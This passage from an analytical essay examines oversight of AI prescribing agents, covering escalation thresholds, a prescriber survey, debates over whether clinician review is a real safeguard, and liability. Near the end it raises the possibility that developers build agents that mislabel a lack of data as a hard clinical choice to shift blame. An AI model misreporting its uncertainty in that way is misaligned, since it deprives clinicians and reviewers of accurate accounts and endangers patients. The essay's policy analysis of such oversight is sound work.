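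California's law on health insurers, in force since January 2025, treats approvals and refusals differently. Software may not deny, delay or change care on the grounds that it isn't medically necessary. A licensed physician or another qualified professional must make that decision after considering the patient's own history. The law doesn't require a clinician to approve care that the software would allow. This is a risk gate, based on the idea that wrongly refusing care does more harm than wrongly paying for it. A prescribing agent would need gates on both approvals and refusals, because renewing a drug that a hospital has stopped can be as dangerous as refusing one the patient needs.

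Requiring a clinician to make the decision doesn't guarantee that she studies the case. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. If the figure is right, the doctors could hardly have read the claims they denied.

Some other states are moving towards less review. KSL reports that Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, and that lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have proposed licensing AI medical services.

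### What prescribers want

*The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports an anonymous online survey of 136 American prescribers about agents that issue prescriptions without a clinician reviewing each one. Three-quarters of the respondents were physicians, and nearly all the rest were nurse practitioners. Most worked for one university-associated hospital system, so they may not represent prescribers elsewhere.

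Few of them supported AI prescribing without a clinician's signature. Support was highest for refills of low-risk drugs, at 23.5% for patients without complex medical problems and 14% for patients with them. It was 5% or less for new prescriptions and refills of high-risk drugs.

The main question was how much a calibrated escalation mechanism would affect respondents' willingness to permit AI prescribing. Most (67.4%) chose the strongest answer, that they would not permit it without the mechanism.

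The 67.4% may include many clinicians who oppose AI prescribing even with calibration. None of the survey's four answers was for people who would refuse either way, so a clinician who opposed all AI prescribing would probably have picked the strongest one. Given how few clinicians supported AI prescribing for most drugs, there may have been many such respondents. LaRocco and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians did not broadly endorse autonomous prescribing even with calibration.

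The prescribers also rated the safety of two agents relative to one that never escalates, from 1 (much less safe) to 5 (much safer). An agent with calibrated escalation averaged 3.71 and one with uncalibrated escalation averaged 2.06, so they considered uncalibrated escalation less safe than none. They could be right if a clinic trusted the mechanism and dropped its other checks. Otherwise, an agent that escalates a few dangerous cases should be safer than one that escalates none, and respondents may just have reacted to the word "uncalibrated".

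#### Who should set the threshold?

Only 5.3% of respondents thought the AI company should be mainly responsible for setting the escalation threshold. No option won a majority. Regulators, independent clinical boards and bodies that include patients together received 59.5%, but these would be very different decision-makers. The other options included the hospital and the clinician who would review the escalated cases.

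The cost rule shows why respondents might distrust the company. With the invented prices used earlier, the threshold was 1.5% when the whole harm of an error counted. Suppose instead that the company pays the clinician 8 dollars per review but expects to pay only a tenth of any harm to patients, and nothing for their waiting time. A threshold of about 10% would then minimize the company's costs. It wouldn't save money by reviewing even the riskiest 200 requests in the earlier example as a group, though 7% of them were wrong. If it expected to pay only 1% of the harm, it would never gain by escalating a request.

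Other decision-makers have biases too. A hospital may share the company's interest in saving clinician hours. A clinician who expects blame for every mistake may want to see far too many cases, while an overworked one may want to see too few. A regulator gains little from faster renewals but faces criticism after a death, so it may be too cautious. A mixed board could balance these interests, provided it publishes the harm and cost figures behind its choice so that others can dispute them.

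#### What should an escalated case contain?

LaRocco and colleagues also asked what clinicians wanted to see when an agent was unsure. If several drugs were reasonable and the evidence didn't favour one, 71.0% wanted a summary of the options with the agent's confidence in each. If the agent was unsure because it had seen few similar patients in training, only 36.9% wanted the summary, and 46.9% wanted the patient's clinical data without a recommendation.

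The second preference makes sense because a recommendation based on too few similar patients may be wrong, and displaying it could lead the clinician to make the same mistake. Withholding it would only help, though, if the agent could tell that a patient was unusual.

LaRocco and colleagues argue that an agent with all the safeguards they recommend would be more like a heavily supervised advice tool than an autonomous prescriber. That depends on the escalation rate. An agent that escalated 5% of its cases and decided the rest alone would still have considerable autonomy, even if it recorded its reasoning in every case.

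### Is the reviewing clinician a safeguard?

W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, thinks that oversight of medical AI depends too much on individual clinicians. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* summarises his argument that most clinicians lack the time or expertise to evaluate these systems. Some faults are also almost impossible to spot in a single case. Price describes a program that detected pneumonia well at the hospital where it was developed but failed at others, because it had learned features of the building's surroundings and equipment instead of signs of disease. A doctor reading one X-ray would be unlikely to notice this, but comparing the program's results between hospitals would reveal it.

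While clinicians remain in the loop, Price wants them to have clear, limited roles and proper training. In the long term, he wants the FDA and medical organisations to test whether systems work with minimal clinician oversight. Experts could then spot-check random samples. Systems that pass could serve places with few clinicians, where a rule requiring constant review might leave patients without care.

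The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, holds that physicians must stay involved. Its chief executive, John Whyte, warned in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that AI "without physician input" poses serious risks to patients and physicians. Supporters of this view point out that a prescription renewal can reveal a new problem. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gives the example of a patient who mentions a headache or a rash, so a clinician has to work out whether the drug is causing it.

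Price's evidence that clinicians miss AI errors doesn't answer Aaron's point, because finding a new illness is a separate benefit of seeing a clinician. But that benefit comes from talking to the patient, and a physician who approves renewals from a queue never hears about the headache unless the agent asks and records the answer. The example therefore supports regular appointments more than it supports requiring a signature on every renewal.

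A better reply to Price is that even imperfect review is worth having while agents are unproven. A physician who catches only 30% of an agent's errors still protects some patients. LaRocco and colleagues know of only one published prospective trial of autonomous AI prescribing. The drug in that trial suppresses the immune system after a transplant, and physicians could veto the algorithm. So there is very little evidence that prescribing agents can do without a physician.

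Price could answer that relying on the physician allows worse agents onto the market. A regulator might accept an agent that makes three times as many errors as a rival because a physician will review all its renewals. If she catches only 30% of the errors, patients would be safer with the rival working alone.

A regulator could accept both arguments by testing the agent alone first, then requiring review anyway until there is enough evidence from live use. The remaining disagreement is about how much review to require after that. Price would let it fall to spot checks, while Whyte's "physician input" could mean anything from a signature on every renewal to an annual audit. For some agents, human review alone may not be enough. PHTI's workshop concluded that humans can't review every action a mental-health chatbot takes, such as each message it sends, and that other AI systems would have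 to do some of the monitoring.

### Blame without control

It is unclear who would pay if a clinician approved an agent's mistake that harmed a patient. James Hennessy, a healthcare lawyer, says in Managed Healthcare Executive's *Agentic AI may take humans out of the loop* (2026) that there isn't yet enough case law to know how courts will decide. He adds that physicians are still accountable to state licensing boards. A clinic or company may therefore think it safest to have a physician sign every renewal.

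A physician's name on a renewal can suggest more checking than took place. If an agent handles 1,000 renewals a day and one physician has eight hours to approve them, she has about 29 seconds for each. If she catches 30% of the wrong renewals, the other 70% would go out with her signature. She didn't choose the agent or the number of cases, and if she slows down, patients wait. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", because the person absorbs the blame for a system they barely control, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

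If the physician instead had three minutes for each renewal, she could check 160 a day. She could reasonably answer for those, but somebody else would have to answer for the other 840. Keeping her name on all 1,000 would obscure who is responsible for the 840 without making them any safer.

Liability can also discourage a clinician from disagreeing with the AI. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes a doctor who examines a lump in a patient's thyroid and judges it to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. If she follows the tool, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrules it, she has to justify her decision in writing, and she may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the tool was right. A doctor who fears a lawsuit more than a needless biopsy will tend to follow the AI. Her catch rate then falls, and sending her more cases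 won't raise it.

Making the company liable would give it a reason to escalate more. In the earlier calculation, the company's preferred threshold falls from about 10% to just over 1% if it has to pay for all the harm to patients. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds its agent to the same standard as a physician, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Insurance can help compensate patients, but it encourages caution only if the premium rises when the agent makes more mistakes.

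LaRocco and colleagues asked prescribers to assign responsibility, from 0 to 5, in a story where an AI prescription caused a serious reaction. In all four versions, respondents assigned more responsibility to organisations (the AI company, the regulator and the health system) than to individuals. The gap was smallest when the agent had reported low confidence and escalated the case, and the clinician had agreed with its choice. Respondents assigned the least responsibility to patients in every version, even though the patients had consented to the use of AI.

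The researchers conclude that clinicians accept more responsibility when the agent reports its uncertainty. But in both versions where the agent reported its confidence, the clinician also reviewed and approved the prescription, and her approval alone could explain most of the difference. When only the agent's confidence changed, from high to low, the clinician's share of responsibility rose by just 0.16 points. The ratings also reflect what prescribers consider fair, and a court might decide differently.

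LaRocco and colleagues suggest dividing liability by the cause of the uncertainty. If several treatments were reasonable, the clinician who chose between them would be liable. If the agent had too little data on similar patients and failed to detect this, the developer would be liable. This matches liability to control better than blaming whoever signed off, but it also gives developers a reason to build agents that label a lack of data as a difficult clinical choice. After an injury, an independent reviewer would have to check those labels against the records the agent had at the time.
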